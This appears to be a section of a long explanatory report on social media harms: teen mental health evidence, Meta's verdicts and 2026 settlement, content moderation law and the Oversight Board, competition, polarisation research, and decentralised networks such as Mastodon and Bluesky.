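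Jean Twenge, a psychologist who has long worked with Haidt, adds data from more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours rose. In Western Europe, girls who used it for more than seven hours a day scored almost a point lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than those who used it for less than an hour. For boys, the gap was about half a point in Western Europe and close to zero in most other countries.

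The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book for Nature in 2024, objects that such differences don't show what causes what. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. She argues that studies that follow the same young people over time support this explanation more than Haidt's, and that he neglects other causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and discrimination.

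Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, has questioned the size of the link. In 2019 he and Amy Orben analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Twenge and Haidt replied that this figure hid a stronger link between social media and girls' unhappiness, because it combined social media with television and other uses, and girls with boys.

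When Allcott and colleagues analysed their data from the 2020 election experiment with the usual non-experimental methods, the results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and were sometimes in the opposite direction. A correlation, whether strong or weak, is therefore poor evidence about whether social media harms teenagers. The large experiments can't settle the question either, because their participants were adults.

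On the historical question, the critics' best evidence comes from the rest of the world. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, young people's well-being fell both absolutely and relative to adults' only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though teenagers elsewhere use social media about as much. Haidt could still be right if social media is more harmful in those countries, and its link with unhappiness is indeed stronger there. But the World Happiness Report says this difference isn't large enough to explain the fall. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, a sense of belonging at school made about four times as much difference to life satisfaction as social media use did.

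The report's editors conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries. That is reasonable for the heaviest users, particularly girls, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it explains. Official reviews help less than they should. Przybylski and a colleague examined three prominent reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

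In December 2025 Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16, which was meant to take a whole age group off them at once. If the law works as intended, it may soon provide better evidence of what happens when users leave together, which experiments on individuals can't show.

### What Facebook's own research showed

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The newspaper reported in September that Facebook knew Instagram was toxic for teenage girls. One internal slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

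The slide left out that the figure came only from girls who already had problems with body image, 32% of whom said that Instagram made them feel worse. If 400 of 1,000 girls have such problems, that is 128 of the 1,000, or about one in eight. Facebook also pointed out that some girls in the same group said Instagram made them feel better. The survey recorded what the girls believed, and they may have overestimated or underestimated Instagram's effect, because people can't easily tell how they would have felt without it.

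The documents are therefore weak evidence of how much harm Instagram did, but strong evidence of what the company knew. Facebook's researchers had told their managers that a substantial number of girls blamed the app, while its executives were publicly stressing the benefits of social media. Other documents described staff warnings that the News Feed's 2018 shift towards friends and family was rewarding angry posts. This evidence matters in court because a company's liability often depends on what it knew and what it told the public.

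### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million in damages against Meta and YouTube. It found them liable for harming her health by designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Her lawyers challenged the design of the apps rather than the posts on them, which helped her case avoid the law that had blocked the Rohingya refugees' lawsuit. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in July Meta appealed, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

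In a civil case in California, jurors need only find it more likely than not that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the main cause. The jury decided this about one woman in her particular circumstances, so its verdict doesn't show how many other people the apps have harmed.

The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about how safe children were on its platforms, including from sexual predators. The jury didn't have to decide whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed. The $375 million was a penalty, not an estimate of the damage to children's health.

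Meta agreed to settle the largest case on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. The settlement is with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large social media companies agree to similar protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum is about $1.2 billion a year, well under 1% of Meta's annual revenue.

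Meta denied the allegations, and the deal is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the Social Media Victims Law Center notes in *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General*. Families and school districts can still sue. Because the trial stopped early, no jury or judge ruled on the states' evidence that Instagram had harmed young people's mental health. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid the cost and publicity of a long trial. The deal still needed a court's approval when the states announced it.

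The terms may do more than the money. They include daily time limits, blocks at night, restricted access during school hours and stronger age checks, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). If a girl gives up Instagram at night on her own, she may miss her friends' conversations, but she misses much less if the app blocks them too. But the limits cover only Meta's apps, so unless its rivals adopt similar ones, the conversations can move to TikTok or Snapchat.

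## Who decides what may be said when a few companies hold the channels?

Meta's settlement with the states limits when teenagers can use Instagram, but Meta still writes the rules on what anyone may post there. American law leaves such rules to the companies and stops the government from overriding most of them. For years the left complained that the platforms removed too little and the right that they removed too much. Since 2022 several platforms have changed owners or policies, and some complaints that used to come from one side now come from the other. Users still have no vote on the rules, and the best-known attempt to give them a fair hearing covers very few cases.

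### How a post comes down

Content moderation is how a platform decides which posts and accounts to remove, label, demote or allow. These decisions start from written rules, which at Facebook cover incitement, bullying, hate speech, nudity and much else, with exceptions for newsworthy posts. Software compares new posts with copies of banned material and estimates how likely each post is to break a rule. It removes the clearest violations and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, most of whom work for contractors. A user whose post is removed can usually appeal.

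In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech and almost 9 million of bullying, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a ruling on state laws that restrict moderation. Even accurate software makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose people write a billion posts a day and one in a thousand breaks a rule. Software that catches 90% of the bad posts and wrongly flags one in a thousand good ones will flag 900,000 bad posts and 999,000 good ones each day. Meta said in January 2025 that it had been removing millions of posts a day and that 10% to 20% of these removals might have been mistakes.

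For *The New Governors* (2017), the law professor Kate Klonick interviewed people who had written platforms' early rules on what users could post. Facebook's first reviewers had about a page of guidance, which told them to take down anything that made them feel bad. That stopped working when the company hired reviewers in many countries, because different things made them feel bad, so Facebook wrote long, detailed rules that everyone could apply the same way. Klonick concluded that platforms had come to resemble governments, in that they write rules, enforce them and hear appeals.

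### Why American law leaves it to the companies

Section 230, the law that defeated the Rohingya refugees' lawsuit, grew out of two libel cases. In 1991 a court ruled that the online service CompuServe was not responsible for a libel because it didn't check what appeared on its forums. In 1995 another court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be responsible, because Prodigy did remove offensive posts. Companies that feared lawsuits therefore had a reason not to moderate. Congress removed that reason in 1996 by protecting companies from lawsuits over what they leave up and what they remove in good faith.

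The protection has since weakened. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't make companies immune from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a series of posts on a technology blog that supports the law, object that its main value was ending baseless cases at the earliest moment, before they became expensive.

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. According to an article on Klonick's work in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the government can punish fraud and true threats but not most harassment, hate speech or falsehood. Most posts that people want removed are therefore legal in the United States, and only the companies can remove them.

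Calling themselves "platforms" helped the companies keep this freedom without taking much responsibility for it. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie examined the word in a 2010 paper, when YouTube and Facebook were starting to use it to describe themselves to users, advertisers and investors (Gillespie 2017, *The Platform Metaphor, Revisited*). It suggests a raised, level surface from which anyone may speak. This appeals to users, and it could also help a company avoid liability for what it hosts, according to *"Platforms" and Positioning*, a blog post about the paper. The word is accurate in that users write the posts, but it leaves out the company's role in ranking and removing them.

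### A photograph, a president and an app

In September 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack. A Norwegian writer had posted it in a series on pictures that changed the history of war. Facebook also deleted it from the page of Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper, and then from the page of the prime minister, Erna Solberg. In an open letter on the newspaper's front page, Aftenposten's editor called Zuckerberg the world's most powerful editor. Facebook first answered that it was hard to allow one photograph of a naked child and not others, then reversed its decision.

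A rule against pictures of naked children is a good rule, but a reviewer with a few seconds per picture will sometimes apply it badly. It is worrying that correcting the mistake took a national newspaper and a prime minister, because few people who lose a post can call on either.

The largest dispute followed the attack on the Capitol by Donald Trump's supporters on 6 January 2021. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January, and Twitter, where he had about 88 million followers, banned him permanently on 8 January. Both companies said his posts risked causing more violence. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor and no ally of Trump, called the ban "problematic" through her spokesman. She thought lawmakers, not company managers, should set the limits of free speech.

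Many of Trump's supporters moved to Parler, a small network with looser rules. Within three days Google and Apple had removed it from their app stores and Amazon had stopped renting it servers, which took it offline for about five weeks. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts to Parler for encouraging violence and that Parler had been too slow to deal with them. A judge refused to order Amazon to host Parler again. The companies may well have been right about the posts. But defenders of private moderation tell people who dislike a platform's rules to build another one, and Parler had done that. Three companies could still shut it down because they controlled the infrastructure it depended on.

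### Two complaints about one power

After 2016 the left mostly wanted platforms to remove more content, while the right wanted them to remove less. *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers* (Inserra, 2024) cites New York's law on online hate speech as an example of the left's efforts. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the sponsor of a Texas law complained of "West Coast oligarchs" who silenced conservatives, and Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, spoke of "Big Tech oligarchs". The left had also been saying for years that these executives were too powerful.

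Conservatives were right that platforms punished them more often. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended afterwards as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality, so a neutral rule against misinformation would also have led to more suspensions among them. The study can't show whether Twitter's rules were neutral.

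Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in October 2022, saying that he wanted to protect free speech. He restored Trump's account in November after an online poll. In December the company suspended several journalists who had reported on an account that tracked his private jet. For about a day that month, it also forbade users to promote or link to their accounts on rivals such as Facebook and Mastodon, a rule that would have made it harder for people to take their followers elsewhere.

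In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg, who still controlled Meta, ended its American fact-checking programme, which he called politically biased. Users would write corrections instead. He also loosened the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. He admitted that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts. Trump had earlier threatened Zuckerberg with prison and, when asked, said Meta was "probably" responding to his threats.

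Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it banned, for fear that China's government would collect Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. In January 2026 a new company took over the business, including moderation in the United States. The software firm Oracle and two investment firms each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance holds just under 20%. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, and within days users were complaining that the app hid videos critical of the government. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders could not check this directly, just as they had been unable to check whether ByteDance was favouring China.

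### What the Supreme Court decided

Florida and Texas passed laws limiting content moderation in 2021. Florida's law barred large platforms from closing politicians' accounts. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, called it retaliation for supposed censorship of conservatives. The Texas law barred platforms with more than 50 million users from removing, demoting or labelling posts because of their viewpoint. The state's lawyer said a platform could remove all posts about al-Qaeda, but could not remove posts praising the group while keeping those condemning it.

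In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not looked at everything the laws covered, such as private messages. But five of the nine justices said that a feed edited under a company's own rules is the company's expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. They said a state can't change the feed to get a better balance of opinion, even if the company publishes nearly everything it receives.

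Texas had stressed the platforms' market power, and the majority left more room for that argument in competition policy. In the 1990s the court had upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, because they were meant to keep the stations in business and not to change the mix of opinions. A law that makes it easier to leave a platform is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than one that requires the platform to carry particular views.

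Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no rules about content. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, concludes that companies will have to prove that their other choices are expressive, while EFF sees a broad right to moderate. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a human being has made the choice that the Constitution protects if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool works out what is hateful.

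Florida's law has still not taken effect. In June 2026 a judge declined to decide the case without a trial, according to NetChoice, the trade association that brought it. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) reported that the judge had called the law "literally impossible" to obey.

The other case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), concerned private government pressure on platforms. During the pandemic, officials in Joe Biden's administration urged platforms to remove false claims about vaccines, and Missouri, Louisiana and five users sued. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the plaintiffs could not bring the case because they had not shown that an official was likely to cause a platform to restrict one of them in the near future. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and Facebook had begun restricting the plaintiff with the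 best evidence before almost all of its contacts with the officials. The majority therefore did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, saw "all the hallmarks of coercion" in the White House's campaign, according to the National Constitution Center.

Trump's administration settled the case in March 2026. For ten years, three federal health and cybersecurity bodies may not threaten to punish platforms that leave protected speech up. They may still give platforms information or call a post wrong, according to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The settlement protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and posts by officials of the two states, Particle News reported, though the Louisiana Attorney General celebrated the end of an "assault on free speech" in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* It doesn't bind the White House,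 whose pressure Alito had objected to, or the Justice Department. In October 2025, U.S. Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and Apple did so the same day. A government can keep an app off nearly every phone by persuading two companies not to carry it.

### A court for Facebook

Facebook responded to its critics by creating the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that began hearing cases in 2020. Facebook put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that managers could not cut its budget after an unwelcome ruling. The board's decisions on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not.

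In May 2021, Facebook's Oversight Board ruled that the company had been right to suspend Trump but wrong to do so indefinitely, a penalty its rules did not include. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. The board had made the company explain itself and follow its own rules, which no American court could have done. Meta has also adopted many of the board's recommendations, such as telling more users which rule they broke.

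Meta's Oversight Board can take up very few of the cases users bring to it. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 full decisions, or about one for every 100,000 appeals. It also depends on Meta for information, and in 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully open about a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from normal enforcement. When Zuckerberg rewrote the rules in January 2025, the board could only criticise him afterwards for acting hastily.

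The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in 2022 that reviewing single posts misses most of what matters, such as how a company sets its software or where it hires reviewers. Kate Klonick replied in a 2023 Harvard Law Review article, using its title to accuse this approach of attacking "straw men". Douek's point seems right about the Oversight Board, because a hundred more Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015 would have helped Myanmar more than a hundred good rulings on Burmese posts.

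### Can users go elsewhere?

Inserra, of the libertarian Cato Institute, defends private moderation as the way companies express their preferences and create the kind of space they want. He accepts that platforms may be biased but expects governments to make matters worse. Much of this is convincing. A forum for knitters should be free to ban politics, and a large network that had to carry all legal speech would fill with abuse and drive many people away.

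The defence is weaker where it assumes that unhappy users can leave. Trump founded his own network, Truth Social, but at the end of 2022 he had fewer than 5 million followers there, compared with 88 million on Twitter before it banned him. He still won the 2024 election, but reporters repeat whatever a former president posts. An activist or a small business that loses nine-tenths of its audience doesn't get that coverage. Leaving has become somewhat easier, since more than 20 million people had joined Bluesky, a rival to X, by late 2024. But they needed their friends to move too, and Bluesky depends on Apple and Google to carry its app.

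### Two proposals from 2026

Daniel Kreiss and Lorcan Neill, of the University of North Carolina, are concerned with countries where the government itself threatens democracy. In the interview *Why Social Media Platforms Should Adopt a 'Militant Democracy' Framework* (Hendrix, 2026), they explain that they borrowed the idea of "militant democracy" from the 1930s, when fascists were using elections and free speech to gain power and then abolishing both. The idea is that a democracy may restrict the rights of people who would destroy it, for example by banning a party. Kreiss and Neill want platforms to base their own policies on democratic principles. They oppose more state regulation where democracy is failing, which Kreiss compares to "giving the car keys to the drunk", because an autocrat would use it against free media.

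The removal of ICEBlock supports their warning about the state, but their remedy relies on executives who may fear the government or agree with it. It would also let those executives judge which politicians endanger democracy, and half the country may reject that judgement, as it did in 2021.

In *Restricting Platform Creep*, published the same year, Yale legal scholar Chinmayi Arun doubts that better company policies would be enough. Arun uses "platform creep" for the gradual spread of a few companies' influence in three directions. The companies control more of what people say and whom they meet, increasingly through AI that replaces human moderators. They gain influence over the press and universities, which might otherwise check them. They also shape the laws and the public debate about how to regulate them. Musk is a good example of the last, since he bought a network, used it to campaign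 for Trump and then worked in his government.

Arun argues that antitrust law can curb one firm's power but can't change the habits of a whole industry. Rules for platforms can change those habits, she argues, but don't reduce the companies' political influence. She therefore proposes combining measures, including structural regulation, privacy law and support for the press and other cultural institutions. Her concept is broad, and some of what it describes has other causes, as the newspapers' losses to Craigslist show. Her claim that regulation tends to fail unless it deals with all three problems is also hard to test, because very few laws have tried to deal with them all.

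## Is concentration the cause of the harm?

Arun proposes several remedies at once, but many critics think the platforms' harms have one main cause. Some blame monopoly, while others blame advertising, addictive design or the users themselves. Concentration best explains harms such as arbitrary bans and rising fees for sellers, which come from one owner's power over people who can't easily leave. It doesn't explain rumours, false news and political hostility well, since these also appear on small networks and on services that compete fiercely.

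### Four diagnoses

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, and Tim Wu both blame monopoly. In a 2017 article about Amazon, Khan argued that American competition law focused too much on prices and so missed the power of companies that charge consumers little or nothing. Wu made a similar case against Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). In 2019 a committee at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center added that a free service without strong rivals can let its quality fall instead of raising its price, for example by collecting more data. If they are right, more competition should reduce the harm.

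Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, blames the harm on a business model she calls "surveillance capitalism". She argues in her 2019 book that companies collect more data than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell advertisers the benefit of those predictions. She expects companies to learn to nudge people towards the predicted behaviour, because that is the surest way to make a prediction come true. If she is right, splitting Facebook into three companies that all earn money this way would not help, and harm should appear wherever companies use this model and be rarer elsewhere.

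Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, blames the harm on features that companies build to hold people's attention. He compares refreshing a feed to pulling the lever of a slot machine, because people keep doing it for an unpredictable reward. On this view, the same company could do much less harm with a different design.

Sceptics think that most of the harm comes from old divisions and people's own tastes. Some people want stories that flatter their side, and politicians and television supply plenty of these. If the sceptics are right, neither breaking up the big platforms nor redesigning their feeds will change much.

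### Competition for attention

People give a free service their attention and their data, and competition can reduce how much they have to give. If one app shows twelve advertisements an hour and an equally good rival shows six, the first app will have to cut back. Facebook's history gives this idea some support. The lawyer Dina Srinivasan argued in 2019 that Facebook had won users from MySpace partly by promising more privacy. Facebook closed an unpopular tracking programme, Beacon, in 2009. In 2014, when its early rivals had faded, it began using people's browsing on other websites to choose their advertisements. This is only one company, but the timing is what Khan and Wu would expect.

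Services also compete for users' time, and this can have the opposite effect. Suppose two apps share an hour of each user's day and each earns one cent a minute. If both keep their feeds calm, each earns 30 cents per user a day. An app that fills its feed with quarrels takes ten minutes from a calm rival, but it loses five cents because advertisers are wary and moderation costs more. The table shows what each app earns.

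| | App B stays calm | App B promotes quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| App A stays calm | A 30, B 30 | A 20, B 35 |
| App A promotes quarrels | A 35, B 20 | A 25, B 25 |

Each app earns five cents more by promoting quarrels, whatever the other does, so both promote them and earn 25 cents each. A single owner of both apps would not promote quarrels, because they would only move minutes from one of its apps to the other. But if quarrels made people spend 80 minutes on the apps instead of 60, the owner would earn 70 cents instead of 60, so it would promote them too.

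Real apps do seem to take much of their users' time from one another, since people who left Facebook or Instagram in the 2020 election experiment mostly moved to other apps. The problem is also older than the internet. In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), Wu himself describes the New York Sun, which from 1833 sold for a penny and relied on advertising. In 1835, when it had several competitors, it falsely reported that an astronomer had seen winged people on the Moon.

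Competition therefore helps most with things users can easily notice, such as the number of advertisements. It is less likely to help when people click on posts they don't value, as Milli and colleagues found people did with the political tweets that Twitter's ranking picked. It also does little for people who aren't users. A Rohingya villager without a phone, for example, would have gained nothing from a rival network that her neighbours enjoyed more.

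### What TikTok changed

TikTok is the best available test of whether concentration causes the harm, because it is the largest new rival Facebook and Instagram have faced. The judge in the FTC's case against Meta found that it competes with them. TikTok launched outside China in 2017 and had a billion monthly users by 2021. Its feed is mostly short videos by strangers and adjusts to how long a person watches each one. Newcomers can enjoy it without having friends there, which helped TikTok overcome the network effect.

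Instagram copied the format with Reels in 2020, and YouTube copied it with Shorts. Facebook also filled with strangers' videos. Many users enjoy TikTok, and it gave unknown performers a way to reach millions of people. But TikTok made the older apps more like itself, and it does not seem to have been less harmful than they were. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, TikTok users would have paid more than Instagram users to have everyone at their university quit the app.

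One more rival with the same business model, TikTok, was not enough to prevent the harm. Khan and Wu could reasonably answer that a market with three or four giants is hardly competitive, and that TikTok is no substitute for Facebook as a way to keep up with relatives. But network effects make a market with dozens of large social networks unlikely, so a theory that applies only to such a market would be of little practical use.

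### Harm without advertising

Harm also occurred on services without advertising, which suggests that advertising was not the main cause. WhatsApp carried no advertisements in 2018, when rumours on it led to killings in India. Subscription companies also want people's time, since subscribers who watch a lot are less likely to cancel. In 2017, when Netflix sold no advertising, its head, Reed Hastings, said that it competed with sleep. Amazon could raise its fees because sellers depended on it, whether or not it also sold them advertisements.

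Zuboff's diagnosis fits the loss of privacy best, because a company that doesn't sell targeted advertising has less reason to track people across the web. It also fits some false news, since the teenagers in Veles would not have invented stories about Clinton and Trump if advertisers hadn't paid for the clicks.

Harris's diagnosis has been tested more directly, and the results depend on what was changed. WhatsApp says forwarding fell after it set limits. Moving hostile posts down the feed on X made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party, while chronological feeds on Facebook had no detectable effect on attitudes. Companies can reduce some harms by redesigning their services, but researchers have found only small political effects so far.

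### Did polarisation follow the internet?

Before blaming any feature of the platforms for political hostility, we have to ask whether hostility grew where people used them. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combines 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over about four decades and converts people's feelings about political parties to a scale from 0 to 100. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own side 27.4 points above the other, and by 2020 the gap was 56.3 points.

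Polarisation rose in six of the twelve countries and fell in the other six, including Britain, Japan and Germany. It rose fastest in the United States, by 5.6 points a decade. People went online in all twelve, but polarisation did not grow faster where the share getting news online grew faster. It tended to grow faster where political elites had moved further apart. In an earlier version of the study, with nine countries, Boxell and colleagues thought the spread of the internet fitted the results less well than causes more particular to the United States, such as partisan cable news.

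The trends since 2000 are less reassuring. Polarisation has risen in every country except Britain and Germany, though hardly at all in some, and in America it has risen more than three times as fast as it did before 2000. But only Germany has more than seven surveys from this period, and only the American rise is statistically significant. These figures count against the idea that a few dominant platforms polarise every country they enter. They can't rule out that platforms worsened polarisation in some countries, just as VKontakte increased hate crime only in cities that already had strong nationalist support.

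In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined eight measures of polarisation among Americans and found that polarisation had risen more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people used the internet and social media least. A companion article, *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, reports that Trump's gains over earlier Republican candidates were, if anything, larger among the groups least active online.

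This doesn't rule out the internet as a cause. Gentzkow wrote in Stanford Magazine that young people might pass on their hostility to older relatives, or television might copy what is popular on social media. But he and his co-authors argued in a brief for the Cato Institute that such indirect effects would have to be quite large compared with the direct effect on users for the internet to be the main cause.

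### The sceptics and their critics

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the sceptics. It argues that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme material most people see, and that public debate blames algorithms for what people seek out themselves. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, but untrustworthy sites supplied 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter during the 2016 campaign.

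Large view counts can be misleading. The 20 most popular Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views in total, only 0.04% of all views on the site. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of the exposure to extremist channels. Many of these users subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist videos. David Rothschild, a Microsoft economist and one of the researchers, said in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

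Parler's shutdown in January 2021 is some of the best evidence that demand for fringe material matters. According to research that Budak and colleagues cite, users moved to similar sites, so overall consumption of such material did not fall noticeably.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and western Europe, and the sceptics expect more false and extreme material elsewhere. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time was spent on content from outside the United States. A low average can also hide serious harm, because even a few people can commit hate crimes.

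An older and broader review had more negative findings. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) examined 496 articles. In most of them, greater use of digital media was associated with lower trust in institutions and with more polarisation, hate and populism. It was also associated with more political participation, and the benefits appeared mainly in emerging democracies. Only 24 of the articles could support claims about cause and effect, but their results were mostly similar.

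The review counts how many effects go in each direction, giving a tiny effect the same weight as a large one, so its conclusions can differ from the sceptics' without contradicting their figures. It also covers everything from broadband access to Twitter. Where it finds harm, the cause might be the dominant platforms or simply the internet, and a break-up would help only if it is the platforms.

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reject sceptics' claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it doesn't affect behaviour. A commentary on their work, *Misinformation is a symptom*, replies that people who already distrust institutions are more willing to believe false stories, so a person who refuses a vaccine after reading one might have refused it anyway.

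In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments on which the sceptics partly rely, in which people leave a platform for a few weeks, can miss the effects of long-term use. Long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, would forget very little if they stopped for a week, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

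*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) recommends experiments that assign whole groups of people, instead of individuals, to give up social media. Even these experiments would miss changes in the wider culture.

These objections show that large effects are possible, but they aren't evidence that such effects exist. The sceptics have good evidence that most people in rich democracies see little false news, but weaker evidence that social media has had little effect on society as a whole. Budak and colleagues think that its effect on society as a whole probably can't be determined.

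### Networks that nobody owns

Networks without a single owner offer another test of whether monopoly causes the harm. Their best-known defence is *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay by Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2019. Masnick proposed that posts should travel over an open protocol, as email does, while many companies compete to offer apps and filters. A person banned from one app could use another, and people who didn't want to read his posts could choose a filter that hid them. Masnick concedes that a single owner can often add features and fix faults much faster.

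Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay in December 2019 when he announced a team called Bluesky to work on such a protocol, as Masnick (2019) reported in Reason. Bluesky later became a separate company, and Masnick joined its board in 2024.

Mastodon, which began in 2016, is older. Volunteers and organisations run thousands of separate servers, and a user of one can follow people on the others. Mastodon has a chronological main feed and no advertisements. Mastodon and other services that use compatible protocols form a network called the Fediverse, which had over 15 million users and 22,000 servers in February 2025, according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025).

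Even on Mastodon, users concentrate on a few servers. Newcomers from commercial networks tend to join the largest, mastodon.social, which Mastodon's developers run. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) cites an older estimate that 10% of the servers had 52% of the users. But the owner of a large server has less power than Facebook does, because a user who dislikes the rules can move to another server and take her followers with her, though not her old posts.

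Each Mastodon server sets its own rules and can block other servers completely. In *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) studied 5,413 servers over a year and recorded about 45,000 blocks between them on an average day. Some 932 servers blocked others, and 4,848 were blocked at some point. The researchers conclude that blocking isolates servers that break the usual norms, without the need for a central authority. In their model of how information spreads, blocking also produces echo chambers.

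Isolating a server doesn't remove its material. In 2019 Gab, a network popular with the far right, adopted Mastodon's software. Many servers blocked it, but nobody could shut it down. Small servers may also lack the tools to find illegal material. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 112 matches with known images of child sexual abuse among about 325,000 posts on large Mastodon servers over two days.

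Bluesky divides a social network into parts that different people can run. A server stores each user's posts, and a relay combines the posts from all these servers into a public stream. Anyone can write a feed that selects posts from the stream, or a "labeler" that marks posts as sexual or rude so that apps can hide them. If the company behind Bluesky turned against its users, they could move their data to new servers and continue on a copy of the app, according to *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026).

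In practice, most Bluesky users rely on the company. All of its nearly 40 million users get its moderation service by default and have to seek out any others. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) notes that the company also runs the direct messages and enforces a basic level of moderation across the network. The company applies extra restrictions in some countries to comply with local authorities. In Turkey, it hid 25 accounts and six posts in 2025, and users there had no setting to turn this off.

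Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked how well the company's moderation works. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. But in a sample of 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had labelled, so it had caught only about 22%. The service typically labelled pornography within seven seconds but took more than eight days to label a post as rude. It most often took down posts that wished violent death on political leaders, so there is still plenty of hostility on a network with no single ranked feed.

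The researchers made these judgements themselves, and people disagree about what is rude. Nobody can say whether Facebook does better, because unlike Bluesky, it doesn't publish a log of its moderation decisions. This openness is one of the clearest benefits of Bluesky's protocol, because it let outsiders check the company's moderation without its permission, which the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 could not do.

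Who joins a network also matters. During the 2026 war with Iran, attention on Bluesky was spread across nearly all the events that researchers followed, according to *Elite Proxies, Algorithmic Bottlenecks, and Multi-Platform Information Cascades* (2026), yet the two most popular posts in their data were about Donald Trump's own posting. Academics, journalists and people on the left were among the keenest early users, and a different crowd might have used the same software very differently. Bluesky and Mastodon are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if everyone moved to such networks.

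### An artificial network

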